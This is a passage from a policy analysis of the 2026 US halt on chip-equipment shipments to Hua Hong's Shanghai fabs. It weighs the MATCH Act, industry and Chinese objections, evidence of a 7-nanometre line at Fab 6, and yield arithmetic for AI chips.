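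Servicing may matter as much as sales. McGuire doubts that China could keep its immersion machines running without ASML's engineers, who still work at advanced Chinese fabs. The House text would require a licence to service anything in a covered facility and would require officials to refuse it. Negotiators have since softened this provision. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools instead of facing an outright ban. The original text already formally required a licence, so the effect of the change depends on whether officials may now grant licences and how often they do.

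The House text gives allied governments a deadline to adopt matching controls:

- Within 60 days of enactment, US agencies must list the equipment and facilities that the law covers.
- Within 150 days, they must either certify that all allied supplier countries have matching controls or name those that don't. They must then extend US controls to exports from the countries they name.
- They may postpone the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, if allies are taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls.
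- They may lift the extra controls for an ally that complies, but must restore them if it later weakens its own rules.

The whole Act would expire after five years.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. In July, lawmakers moved to add three export control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, a move that *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) called a new escalation. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The remaining obstacle was Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. On 3 December Scott signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according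 to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Faisal goes further and writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. Of the other two measures, one would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class AI processors to China for at least 18 months, and the other would require companies to track advanced AI chips after export. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the MATCH Act has a good chance if it stays in the final text. Its place there isn't guaranteed, since Nvidia lobbied a year earlier, with White House backing, to have a similar chip measure removed from the defence bill.

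Support comes from both parties, though members stress different reasons. Bill Huizenga, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on export controls, spoke of China using the equipment "to modernize its military", according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America's chip making leadership*. The Senate Democrats who announced the companion bill also promised fairer competition for American firms, which already face stricter rules than their foreign competitors.

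### Acting alone or waiting for allies

Supporters agree most about the problem of foreign competitors. McGuire reports the Select Committee's finding that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from Chinese customers off limits to American firms more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by 50%. Critics could use the same figures to argue that American controls simply shift sales to foreign firms. Supporters conclude that the controls should bind those firms too, but they disagree about how to do this.

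McGuire would act first, mainly through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. The US currently exempts 33 allied countries from its chip equipment version of the rule. McGuire would suspend those exemptions at once and restore them for each country that fully matched American controls. He compares this to how Washington built its export control coalition against Russia in 2022. The comparison makes his plan look stronger than it is, because many of those allies already wanted to punish Russia for invading Ukraine.

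FDD's Burnham wants Washington to start by working with Tokyo and Amsterdam to close gaps in their rules, while raising the possibility of using the foreign direct product rule if they don't. The MATCH Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, sets a deadline for carrying out much the same threat. The Senate version calls a diplomatic agreement, with positive incentives, "the best and most sustainable path to alignment", but an ally that turns down the incentives would still face the deadline.

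Impatience with diplomacy has some basis. The Biden administration negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands for years. According to an analysis published by ChinaTalk, the administration's reluctance to use its full leverage led to drawn-out talks and 200 pages of complicated rules. Long talks also give Chinese fabs time to stockpile, a risk the House bill mentions in its conditions for a delay.

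But the threat has to be credible, and the Dutch government is already challenging it. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in late November that the bill goes "way too far" and that the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce it if it passed. McGuire's evidence that such rules work is that American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted fabs in the three months after BIS extended its controls in December 2024. That is weak evidence of how ASML would behave while its own government was urging Washington not to enforce the law.

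Some supporters think the administration could restrict servicing without waiting for Congress. Chiu argues that existing export control rules already allow a response to servicing that helps China's lithography effort. McGuire points to General Prohibition 10, the part of the EAR that forbids people to service or otherwise deal with an item they know has been, or is about to be, exported illegally. He wants BIS to declare that certain blacklisted Chinese fabs have probably obtained equipment illegally or will probably make chips in breach of the rules, so that any company, American or foreign, would need a licence to service their machines. His proposal covers only advanced fabs that BIS has marked on the Entity List, so BIS would have to list Hua Hong's factories before using this method against them.

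## The case against the halt

### Sales lost to foreign rivals

Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA did not answer Reuters' questions about the letters, so the industry's case against them has to be drawn from its trade associations' statements on other controls. The fullest recent statement is an October 2025 filing to BIS by the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue. The filing criticised the rule that extended licence requirements to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted organisation. The association accepted that the US needs export controls but objected to those that bind American companies while leaving their competitors free to sell.

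This objection fits the Hua Hong letters closely. BIS's power to send is-informed letters comes from Part 744, and the association told BIS that allies generally have no equivalent, even those with the same controls on particular technologies. If an American toolmaker had to stop selling to Fab 6, a Japanese competitor could therefore probably begin supplying any machine that Japan doesn't already control immediately. The association calls this "backfill".

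In the earlier example, a Shanghai fab ordered ten American etching machines. If it can buy ten Japanese ones instead, it may lose some months while its engineers adapt their process to them. The American company loses the order, plus the spare parts and servicing it would have sold over the machines' working lives. It may also lose the next order, since a fab that has tuned a process to one company's machine has good reason to buy the same machine again.

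Those sales help pay for research. Designing a new etching machine costs about the same whether the company sells fifty or five hundred, so a lost order leaves the American company with less money for its next design and gives a rival more. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) supported this argument with a forecast by the consultancy BCG that overly broad restrictions would cut US chip revenue by 37% and US market share by 18 percentage points, and would also reduce research spending. The forecast covered sweeping restrictions on a whole industry, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of losing sales to two factories.

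SEMI, the trade association for companies that supply chip factories, has gone further. In comments on an effort to identify "foundational" technologies for new controls, it argued that most chip and chip equipment technology was not essential to US national security, and that American controls would probably fail because so much of the technology was available elsewhere. The availability argument has held up better than the security one, since both parties in Congress now treat chipmaking machines as a security matter.

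The October 2025 filing also casts doubt on the value of being able to apply for a licence. In it, the Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that the bureau had slowed, and in some cases temporarily stopped, processing applications for certain markets, and that its members were waiting for decisions on licences worth billions of dollars. If that was still true in April 2026, a licence requirement for Hua Hong was close to a ban.

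The letters are a better control by the association's own standard, though, than the rule it opposed. It complained that the rule covered thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of affiliates on a presumption, and it asked BIS to name particular parties based on evidence, as the letters do in naming two sites. The association also wanted BIS to find a way to stop foreign suppliers from undercutting the restriction, and there is no public sign that BIS did this before it wrote to the toolmakers.

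Supporters of the halt mostly agree with the industry about the problem, and McGuire himself uses the word "backfilled". But they want to restrict the competitors as well. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would ask allies to require licences for exports to every covered facility, a kind of control over customers that the industry says allies lack.

The industry replies that foreign companies will remove American parts from their products to avoid American rules. McGuire thinks this is nearly impossible for chipmaking machines, because they all contain chips made with US technology, and the best machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron also need components that only American firms make. Both claims may be right, since the association was writing largely about ordinary commercial goods with ready foreign substitutes. McGuire's claim seems stronger for the machines that matter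 to Hua Hong.

The toolmakers want more than equal treatment, however. Equipment suppliers opposed the China-wide bans in the first draft of the MATCH Act, according to TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review*. A ban that covered every country's suppliers would have given no sales to foreign rivals, but the suppliers would still have lost Chinese customers. They therefore have a reason to oppose even controls that apply equally to everyone. Keeping those customers is a legitimate commercial interest, but it is a weaker national security argument than backfill.

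Supporters can also point to the three American companies' large sales to China in 2024, two years after the general rule took effect. The controls had not closed the market that helps pay for the companies' research. It is harder to know whether they would have sold and invested more without controls.

### Beijing's complaint about security and supply chains

The Chinese government seems to have commented on the order itself only once. On 29 April a Reuters reporter asked about it in the last question of the foreign ministry's daily briefing. Lin Jian's whole answer was two sentences long, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on April 29, 2026* (2026). He said that China had made clear its position on US exports of chips to China more than once, and that it hoped Washington would "take concrete actions to keep the global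 supply chains stable and unimpeded". He didn't name Hua Hong, and he spoke of chips although the question was about tools. A few questions earlier he had accused the US of slander over the Panama Canal, so his mild tone here was probably deliberate, with a presidential summit two weeks away.

The following evening Vice Premier He Lifeng held a video call with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. The Chinese side expressed "solemn concern" about recent US restrictive measures, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). Vice Premier He may well have been referring to the letters, but the official account names no specific measure, and Beijing was also unhappy about new US tariff investigations.

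Chinese officials have made the fuller argument only in response to other measures:

- On 25 April, three days before the letters became public, the commerce ministry was answering a question about the MATCH Act and other bills. It opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and threatened "necessary measures" if the bills became law, according to China's Ministry of Commerce's *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. House Foreign Affairs Committee’s Passage*.
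- On 4 June, in its answer about "regulatory loopholes", the same ministry also urged the US to stop discriminatory measures against China, Xinhua reported.
- On 17 November the foreign ministry was answering a question about a US rule on AI chips shipped to companies in five other countries. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026) quotes the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, who also accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law to govern what people do abroad.

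Applied to Hua Hong, the complaint would run roughly as follows. Fab 6 is publicly described as a 28/22-nanometre factory, and chips of that generation go into ordinary products. Washington has stopped lawful trade with it over a suspicion it won't explain. If the letters cover gases and spare parts, the fab may make fewer ordinary chips, and customers with no connection to AI will have to find another supplier. If they also cover machines the toolmakers build outside the United States, Washington is regulating trade between China and third countries.

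American policy partly supports this argument, because the administration lets Nvidia sell China its second-most-powerful AI chips while citing AI chips as the reason to stop shipments of etching machines. Supporters of the halt can answer that Washington can stop next year's chip sales but can't take back a working factory. That answer makes the two policies consistent, but it also implies that the US wants to keep China dependent on American suppliers, which is close to what Beijing accuses it of. Supporters would reply that dependence is itself a security goal when the product has military uses, and at that point the two governments disagree about aims rather than facts.

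Supporters of the halt respond that China itself threatens supply chains. McGuire warns that Beijing could use dependence on Chinese chips to hold the global technology industry hostage. Bessent complained on 30 April about new Chinese rules that lay the groundwork for punishing foreign companies if they move their sourcing out of China. He said the rules had "a chilling effect on global supply chains", according to Reuters' *China, US economic chiefs raise complaints in 'candid' call* (2026). China's conduct weakens its standing to complain, but it doesn't show that the halt was justified.

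No source ties a specific Chinese countermeasure to the Hua Hong order. Reuters comes closest, describing the Chinese supply chain rules and the American tool curbs as two attempts to gain leverage before the summit, but Beijing had begun to roll out its rules in the preceding weeks. Later measures had other stated reasons. China put ten American companies on an export control list on 22 June in response to the Pentagon's expanded list of Chinese military companies, according to China Daily's *China slaps export controls on 10 US firms* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) said in July that a temporary ban on exports of helium, which chip factories use, was meant to protect domestic supply.

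### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Some people who accept the security argument still doubt that the halt will improve security. Charles Wessner, a scholar of innovation policy, told Congress that export controls remain an important tool but may push foreign competitors to develop their own alternatives, and gave Chinese chipmaking equipment and materials as the example. Four days before the Reuters story, a commentary in the state-run China Daily (2026) similarly argued that tighter controls give Beijing a stronger incentive to close the gap.

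Fabs are reluctant to try unproven machines. Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers a month and the chips on a perfect wafer sell for $3,000. (These figures are invented, but the proportions are reasonable.) If a Chinese etching machine lowers the yield by two percentage points compared with an American one, the fab loses $600,000 a month, or $7.2 million a year. A discount of $1 million or $2 million on the machine is far too small to make up for that. So the fab buys the American machine, and the Chinese toolmaker doesn't get to learn what goes wrong with its own machine on a busy production line.

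If a ban makes foreign machines unavailable, the fab's only alternative to the Chinese machine is a line that can't run, so a two-point loss of yield becomes worth accepting. The sale gives the Chinese toolmaker revenue and a demanding customer. Its engineers can then see which wafers fail, trace the faults and build a better second version.

The effect can also spread to unrestricted fabs. Suppose that suddenly losing American parts and servicing would cost such a fab $40 million in idle production. If the fab puts the chance of a cut-off above 18% a year, it should prefer the Chinese machine, despite the $7.2 million annual loss. Each new letter raises the fab's estimate of that chance. American companies then lose sales that Washington never meant to stop, and Washington has less leverage because these fabs no longer need American machines.

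The control weakens itself in this way only if the Chinese machine is close enough to its rival for practice to close the gap. A fab can get by with a slightly worse etcher for a year or two, but no amount of demand will quickly produce an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. The Chinese toolmaker must also be able to get parts. BIS has put most of China's toolmakers on the Entity List, which cuts them off from American components, though McGuire writes that Japanese and other allied suppliers remain largely free to sell to them.

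For the halt to work, foreign rivals must stay out as well. The industry's objection and the self-reliance objection conflict on this point, because Hua Hong can't give the same order to both Tokyo Electron and a Chinese company. If Japanese machines replace the American ones, the American companies lose money but Chinese toolmakers gain little experience. If Washington persuades Japan to join the halt, that answers the American companies' complaint but leaves the whole order to Chinese suppliers. Supporters who want allied controls therefore need a separate answer to the self-reliance objection.

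McGuire answers that these machines are unlike anything China has copied before, including the solar panels and batteries in which it overtook foreign makers. He calls chipmaking tools "literally the hardest thing in the world for China to copy and scale" and puts Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market at only 14% in 2023. He also cites a prediction by ASML's chief executive that China would need 10 to 15 years to match the company's most advanced technology. But that prediction concerns the hardest machine to copy, and the chief executive had a commercial interest in the debate, so it is a poor guide to how soon China could match foreign etching or deposition tools.

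Supporters have a better argument, which is that China was pursuing self-reliance anyway. Beijing set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014, four years before Fujian Jinhua became the first Chinese chipmaker to lose access to American tools. China was already subsidising its toolmakers, so it may not need an American ban to motivate it. But a ban also makes fabs accept a lower yield, which subsidies alone don't do. Chinese toolmakers' market share more than doubled between 2020 and 2023, but subsidies and controls were both growing then, so the increase doesn't show how much each contributed.

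The individual cases are just as hard to interpret. Fujian Jinhua nearly went out of business after its listing, according to McGuire, so losing American tools doesn't reliably produce a self-sufficient fab. SMIC made 7-nanometre chips after its own listing in 2020, but it used a great deal of foreign equipment.

The US could instead keep selling China machines that are good but not the best, so that Chinese fabs stay dependent on them and Chinese toolmakers stay short of customers. Washington once took a similar approach, controlling only the newest technology to stay "a couple of generations ahead". Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected that approach in September 2022 and said that the US must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The choice depends partly on timing. A halt reduces China's capacity at once, while better Chinese tools would take years to arrive.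 Someone who thinks the next few years of AI development will be decisive may favor a halt even if the self-reliance argument is correct.

The halt may give Hua Hong little added incentive to use domestic suppliers, since Chinese chipmakers had already watched Washington cut off their competitors for more than seven years. Reuters' *US Orders Halt on Chip Equipment Shipments to China's No. 2 Chipmaker* (2026) also says that Huali began 7-nanometre research at Fab 6 in 2025, before the letters, with support from SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker backed by Huawei.

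## Do the two factories make advanced chips?

Work on a 7-nanometre process is very probably under way at Fab 6, but no public evidence shows that the factory has begun making such chips in volume. The evidence about Fab 8a is much weaker. News reports are also confusing because they use the name Huali for two companies, only one of which seems to own Fab 6.

### The group and its fabs

The Shanghai city government controls Hua Hong Group. The city's state-asset regulator directly owned 51.74% of the group at the end of 2025, according to 上海市通力律师事务所's legal opinion on the Huali purchase, *关于华虹半导体有限公司发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金暨关联交易之法律意见书* (2026). The group's stake of about 20% in Hua Hong Semiconductor, held mostly through a Cayman Islands company, made it the controlling shareholder.

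In a May 2026 filing answering questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, Hua Hong Semiconductor (华虹半导体, 2026) listed five fabs of its own, none of which made chips more advanced than 40 nanometres. Reuters counted seven fabs in the whole group, according to Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026). Those five plus Huali's Fabs 5 and 6 make seven, so Fab 8a would be an eighth.

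| Fab | Company | Process nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Hua Hong Semiconductor | 90 nm and older |
| 7 | Hua Hong Semiconductor | 90 to 55 nm |
| 9 | Hua Hong Semiconductor | 65 to 40 nm |
| 5 | Huali Microelectronics, now part of Hua Hong Semiconductor | 65 to 40 nm |
| 6 | Probably Huali Integrated Circuit | 28 and 22 nm on the website; 7 nm reported in development |
| 8a | Unknown | Unknown |

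### What Hua Hong Semiconductor bought

According to Hua Hong Semiconductor's *Major and Connected Transaction* (2025), the company agreed on 29 August 2025 to buy 97.5% of Shanghai Huali Microelectronics from the group and three investment funds. A subsidiary already owned the other 2.5%. The two companies competed at 65/55 and 40 nanometres, and the group had promised investors in 2023 to end this competition by moving Huali Microelectronics into the listed company.

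The buyer paid RMB 8.27 billion (about $1.2 billion) in new shares, according to the deal summary from 华虹半导体 (2026). China's securities regulator approved the purchase on 8 July 2026, according to the renamed company's *Further Update on the Major and Connected Transaction* (Hua Hong Grace Semiconductor, 2026). The buyer had issued the shares by mid-September, according to *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake* (Chen, 2026).

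The purchase almost certainly did not include Fab 6. Hua Hong Semiconductor said it was gaining capacity for 38,000 wafers a month at 65/55 and 40 nanometres, and TrendForce (2025) gave the same capacity for Fab 5 alone. The company also told the exchange that after the deal it would handle the group's work at 40 nanometres and above, while an unnamed "Company A" and its subsidiaries would handle everything below 40. Fab 6 operates at 28/22 nanometres, so its work would fall to Company A or its subsidiaries.

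The group seems to have separated the two fabs just before the sale. According to Hua Hong Semiconductor's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026), Huali Microelectronics completed a "company division" in August 2025, the month of the agreement. That October, Caixin Global (2025) still described Huali Microelectronics as controlling the group's sixth fab, but this was probably out of date. The fab's most likely owner now is Shanghai Huali Integrated Circuit Manufacturing, a separate chipmaker under the group's control. Hua Hong Semiconductor told the exchange that only Company A and its subsidiaries did other foundry work in the group, so Huali Integrated Circuit should be one of those subsidiaries.

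In March, Reuters mentioned the purchase alongside the 7-nanometre project and noted that Hua Hong Semiconductor would raise a further RMB 7.56 billion for upgrades and research at "the foundry". On paper, none of this money was for 7-nanometre chips, though the report could easily give that impression. The company planned to spend RMB 3.29 billion on upgrades at Huali Microelectronics and RMB 0.56 billion on its specialty processes. The remaining RMB 3.7 billion was for working capital, debt and fees. The sale also didn't give the group ready cash for Fab 6, because it received shares that it can't sell for three years.

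Investors may have made the same mistake. Shares in Hua Hong Semiconductor rose 12% on the day of the March story, Reuters reported, although the company was not buying the fab the story was about.

The existence of two companies named Huali could also make the scope of the April letters unclear. Freifeld wrote that the letters were meant to stop shipments to Huali as well as to the two sites. If a letter used only the legal name Huali Microelectronics, it would cover Fab 5, which makes ordinary chips, but might not cover the company that owns Fab 6. BIS has probably avoided this gap by naming the sites. But a toolmaker with an order for Fab 5 would still need to know whether the letter covers a building, a company or both.

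### The evidence on Fab 6

Reuters published its account of the 7-nanometre project on 16 March 2026. Different claims in it rest on different numbers of unnamed people, as the version in Dawn makes clear:

| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| Huali is preparing a 7-nanometre process at its plant in Shanghai | Four people |
| Huawei has worked with it on 7-nanometre technology | Three of the four |
| Huali plans capacity for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, and more later | Two of the four |
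| The chip designer Biren is using the line for a prototype | One of the four |
| The research began at Fab 6 in 2025, with support from SiCarrier and other Chinese toolmakers | One separate person |

The central claim is fairly well supported. The link to Fab 6 is weaker because it came from a single person. Freifeld's two sources also named Fab 6 in April, but they were describing what US officials believed, and those officials could have read the March story. McGuire's testimony to Congress had cited the project four months before Reuters published, so the suspicion didn't start with one news report. All these accounts could still go back to the same few people in the industry.

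Huali's website doesn't contradict them. A foundry's website advertises processes that customers can order, and would not normally list one still in development. Announcing 7-nanometre production would also make it harder for Huali to buy American machines, so it has a good reason to keep quiet.

Hua Hong Semiconductor's filing doesn't show whether the two factories make advanced chips either. The company described Company A's range only as below 40 nanometres, which fits a group that stops at 22 nanometres as well as one that is working on 7. It also said that Company A's customers want faster chips, while Hua Hong Semiconductor's own 40-nanometre customers mostly want low power, but the same would be true if Company A were an ordinary 28-nanometre business.

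One argument in the filing seems to count against a 7-nanometre line in Fab 6. Hua Hong Semiconductor told the exchange that a foundry settles a fab's process node when it plans the building, and that going below 40 nanometres takes simultaneous advances in deposition, etching and lithography. If so, a fab built for 28 nanometres could not simply start making 7-nanometre chips. But the company was trying to show that its sister companies would not compete with it, so it had reason to exaggerate how fixed a fab is. According to the same filing, Huali Microelectronics began at 65 nanometres and later developed 55- and 40-nanometre processes.

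The jump from 28 to 7 nanometres is much larger, since it requires fin-shaped transistors and multiple patterning. It is still feasible, because a 28-nanometre fab already has immersion lithography machines. heise online considers it plausible that Hua Hong is adopting SMIC's process. For 7-nanometre production, Huali would need many more deposition, etching and inspection machines. The filing's argument therefore supports the claim that Huali needs new equipment more strongly than the claim that it has no 7-nanometre project.

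Reuters could not determine how efficient the process was or which major equipment suppliers were involved. Hua Hong Group, Huali and Huawei did not respond to its questions. Efficiency is the more important unknown, because a fab can make a few working 7-nanometre chips at great expense long before it can make them at a price customers will pay.

### Huawei, SiCarrier and Biren

Huawei's role is the most important part of the project and the least clear. Three people told Reuters that Huawei was collaborating on the technology, which could mean anything from sharing engineers to promising orders. If Huawei moves some of its AI chip production from SMIC, as it reportedly plans to, a customer of that size would give Huali a reason to build a line even if the early chips were expensive. But Huawei may not follow through, and nobody has reported a date or a volume.

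The toolmaker SiCarrier tested equipment at a site in Shenzhen in 2025, according to the person who described the research at Fab 6. Helping with research is much easier than supplying a production line. Reuters did not report which SiCarrier machines Huali used, if any.

Biren designs graphics processors, the type of chip most often used for AI. The United States put the company on a trade blacklist in 2023, and it soon lost access to TSMC's factories. It therefore needs a Chinese foundry, and SMIC is the only one at this node until Huali's process is ready.

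Reuters' source said Biren was using the line for a "tape-out", the step at which a designer finishes a chip and hands the design to the foundry to make a prototype. To reach it, Biren would have needed Huali's design rules, which specify how small and how close together the chip's features can be. A foundry can write those rules only once its process is reasonably stable, so if the claim is true, Huali had gone well beyond laboratory experiments by March. But a prototype needs only a few wafers and may not work the first time.

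### How one building can hold both kinds of production

Fab 6 could make 28-nanometre chips and also house a 7-nanometre line. A foundry often develops a new process inside a working fab, because the clean room, chemical supply and trained staff are already there. Many machines, such as ion implanters and cleaning tools, can also handle both 28-nanometre and 7-nanometre wafers if engineers change the settings, though some steps need separate machines.

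The new line could also be small. Fab 5 can process 38,000 wafers a month. In a fab of that size, 3,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres would be about 8% of the total, although each would need more machine time because of the extra steps. Someone who toured the building or looked at its sales might take it for an ordinary 28-nanometre fab.

BIS's rules treat the whole building as advanced in this situation. That makes sense for enforcement, since an etching machine bought for one line can often work on the other. But a restriction on Fab 6 will also stop machines for ordinary chips, and Huali can truthfully say that most of the factory's output is permitted.

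### The evidence on Fab 8a

Fab 8a, the site believed to be under construction, does not appear on Huali's website. Freifeld did not give its location, owner, size or intended process, and US officials' reasons for suspecting it are not public.

Hua Hong Semiconductor's filing allows a rough guess about who owns Fab 8a. The company's list of its own fabs skips from 7 to 9. If the company has no Fab 8, and only Company A and its subsidiaries do other foundry work in the group, then Fab 8a probably belongs to them. The filing also describes the business of "Company B", another chipmaker under the group's control, in exactly the same words as that of Huali Integrated Circuit. Company B would be a natural owner for a new fab. But the list may leave out unfinished buildings, and nothing in the filing connects Company B with Fab 8a.

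Even if the guess is right, it only places Fab 8a in the part of the group that makes chips below 40 nanometres, including the 28- and 22-nanometre chips that US rules generally allow. Fab 8a could make more of those chips, 7-nanometre chips or both. If Huali wants to go beyond a few thousand wafers a month, as two of Reuters' sources said, it will need more space than a small part of Fab 6, and Fab 8a would be an obvious choice. That makes it reasonable to suspect, but does not show, that Fab 8a is meant at least partly for 7-nanometre chips.

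Public records could narrow the possibilities. A Chinese factory's environmental permit often lists its planned output and the chemicals it will use, and tenders can show which machines a buyer wants. Satellite images are less useful because they can show how far construction has gone but not which process node a factory will use.

### Whether production has begun

Huali's target for volume production was the end of 2026, and by early December no public report had appeared that it had started. DIGITIMES's *News tagged Hua Hong Semiconductor* has headlines about the 7-nanometre project in March and the US letters in May. Later headlines, up to October, are about older processes, new capacity in Wuxi and agreements with Chinese toolmakers. heise online's March article described a ramp-up planned for the end of the year, although its headline said that the company had reportedly started 7-nanometre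 production.

Hua Hong Semiconductor's own announcements are a poor guide to whether the two factories make advanced chips. Li (2026) reports in *Hua Hong Grace eyes silicon photonics expansion* that in November the company was expanding into silicon photonics, which moves data with light, and power management chips. It didn't need to discuss 7-nanometre chips, because it doesn't seem to own the fab that would make them. The companies that probably own that fab are not listed on a stock exchange, so they don't have to disclose as much.

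So the lack of news is only weak evidence of a delay. SMIC never announced its own first 7-nanometre chips, and outsiders identified them by taking finished products apart. They could identify Huali's chips the same way if a Biren or Huawei processor turns out to differ from the ones SMIC makes. A 7-nanometre wafer spends months in the fab, and the chips then need testing and packaging, so if a line started in late 2026, teardowns might not reveal it until well into 2027.

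### From wafers to AI chips

A few thousand wafers a month sounds like very little. How much it matters depends on how many AI chips those wafers would yield.

Suppose Huali processes 3,000 wafers a month. Each wafer is 300 millimetres across and has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. The foundry cuts it into dies, the rectangles of silicon that become chips. Huawei doesn't publish the size of its AI dies, so the figure used here, 650 square millimetres, is an assumption. AI dies are usually that large, and a lithography machine can't expose much more than 850 square millimetres at once.

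Dividing the wafer's area by the die's gives 109, but the wafer's round edge cuts off some of those dies. A standard approximation for the number lost is π × d / √(2A), where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. This gives 26, which leaves about 83 dies, or roughly 80 after allowing for the gaps between them. At 80 dies per wafer, Huali would start about 240,000 dies a month.

Many of them would not work. If defects fall randomly on the wafer, the share of good dies is roughly e^(−AD), where A is now the die's area in square centimetres and D is the number of serious defects per square centimetre. With 0.14 defects per square centimetre, 87% of one-square-centimetre phone chips would work, but only 40% of 6.5-square-centimetre AI dies would. Multiple patterning lowers the yield further. Each extra exposure can add defects, as heise online points out, and ASML is not allowed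 to sell China the machines that align successive exposures best. Designers can recover some faulty dies by switching off the broken parts.

Analysts told Reuters that SMIC's 7-nanometre yields were still weak, but the article gave no number, and there is no figure for Huali. The table therefore uses three assumed yields. It also assumes two dies per processor, as in some of Huawei's recent designs. The last column compares a full year's output with Huawei's plan for 2026, which IEEE ComSoc reported as up to 1.6 million dies for its Ascend AI processors.

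| Yield | Good dies a month | Processors a month | Good dies a year | Share of Huawei's 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48,000 | 24,000 | 576,000 | 36% |
| 40% | 96,000 | 48,000 | 1,152,000 | 72% |
| 60% | 144,000 | 72,000 | 1,728,000 | 108% |

Output of 3,000 wafers a month would be tiny for TSMC but large for Huawei. At a 40% yield, about 4,200 wafers a month could supply all 1.6 million dies in Huawei's plan. Huawei probably needed fewer new wafers than that, because the plan counted dies already in stock. A second producer of Huali's planned size could therefore matter a great deal to China's supply of AI chips. The 4,200 figure is not an estimate of SMIC's capacity, which also goes to phone processors and chips for other customers.

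The result depends heavily on the assumptions. "A few thousand" could mean 2,000 wafers or 5,000, and output would change in proportion. Huali's first yields could easily be below 20%, as it would be new to the process. The table also shows a full year at full capacity, but a line that reached 3,000 wafers only in December 2026 would add almost nothing to that year's supply. Finally, each good die needs high-speed memory and packaging to become a finished processor, and a shortage of either could limit output more than the supply of dies does.

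Production at Huali might not increase China's total supply of AI chips. If Huawei moved orders from SMIC to Huali and SMIC left the machines idle, the total would stay the same. SMIC would probably use the free capacity for other customers, since it is the only other Chinese foundry at this node and has companies such as Biren to serve, but it might make phone chips instead of AI chips.

By the same arithmetic, if the halt delayed a line of this size by three months, China would lose roughly 72,000 to 216,000 processors, depending on the yield. China would lose far fewer if Huali could quickly buy similar machines elsewhere.

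## Can Hua Hong replace the blocked tools?

Hua Hong can probably find substitutes for most American etching, deposition and cleaning machines within a year, mainly from Japanese and Chinese makers. Inspection and measurement machines are much harder to replace, and a cut in spare parts could hurt Hua Hong sooner than a cut in new machines. Freifeld wrote only that Hua Hong might be able to switch to foreign or Chinese tools, so these judgments rest mostly on evidence about the wider Chinese chip industry.

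### Why 7-nanometre chips take so many extra steps

SMIC's process is the best guide to what Huali would need. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's latest 7-nanometre-class process. Its transistor fins stand about 32 nanometres apart, less than half the spacing that an immersion lithography machine can print in one exposure. They concluded that SMIC doubles the density of its printed lines twice, a method called quadruple patterning:

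1. A lithography machine prints lines 128 nanometres apart.
2. One deposition and two etches double the lines, leaving thin walls 64 nanometres apart.
3. A third etch copies the walls into a sacrificial layer underneath.
4. Another deposition and two more etches double these new lines again, leaving walls 32 nanometres apart.
5. A sixth etch copies the finished pattern into the layer that will become part of the chip.
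6. Further exposures and etches cut the long lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

An ordinary layer takes roughly one deposition, one exposure and one etch. A contributor to the chip industry forum SemiWiki thinks that SMIC's latest process might need only three cuts. If so, a quadruple-patterned layer takes four depositions (the film itself, the sacrificial layer and two coatings), four exposures and nine etches. This count leaves out protective films and cleaning. An extreme ultraviolet machine can print many such layers with a single exposure each.

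Only the tightest layers need quadruple patterning. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, the blogger chentfred describes SMIC patent applications that propose using it in some zones of a chip. In other zones, the fab exposes and etches twice, which gives designers more freedom over the size and spacing of features.

Multiple patterning also makes the chip's dimensions depend on deposition and etching as well as lithography. Suppose the sacrificial lines in step 4 are 16 nanometres wide and the fab coats each side with a 16-nanometre wall. After the fab removes the lines, every gap between walls is 16 nanometres. If the lines come out 18 nanometres wide, the gaps alternate between 18 and 14 nanometres. The fab has to catch that error before it builds more layers on top, so it needs to measure wafers after many of the extra steps.

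Small losses at each step also add up. If 300 extra steps each ruined one chip in a thousand, the fab would lose about 26% of its chips. It therefore needs many etching and deposition machines, and good inspection machines to find which other machines are ruining chips. Lam Research and Applied Materials are strongest in etching and deposition, where they have serious foreign competitors. KLA's inspection machines are the hardest American tools to do without.

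### Machines that Hua Hong already has

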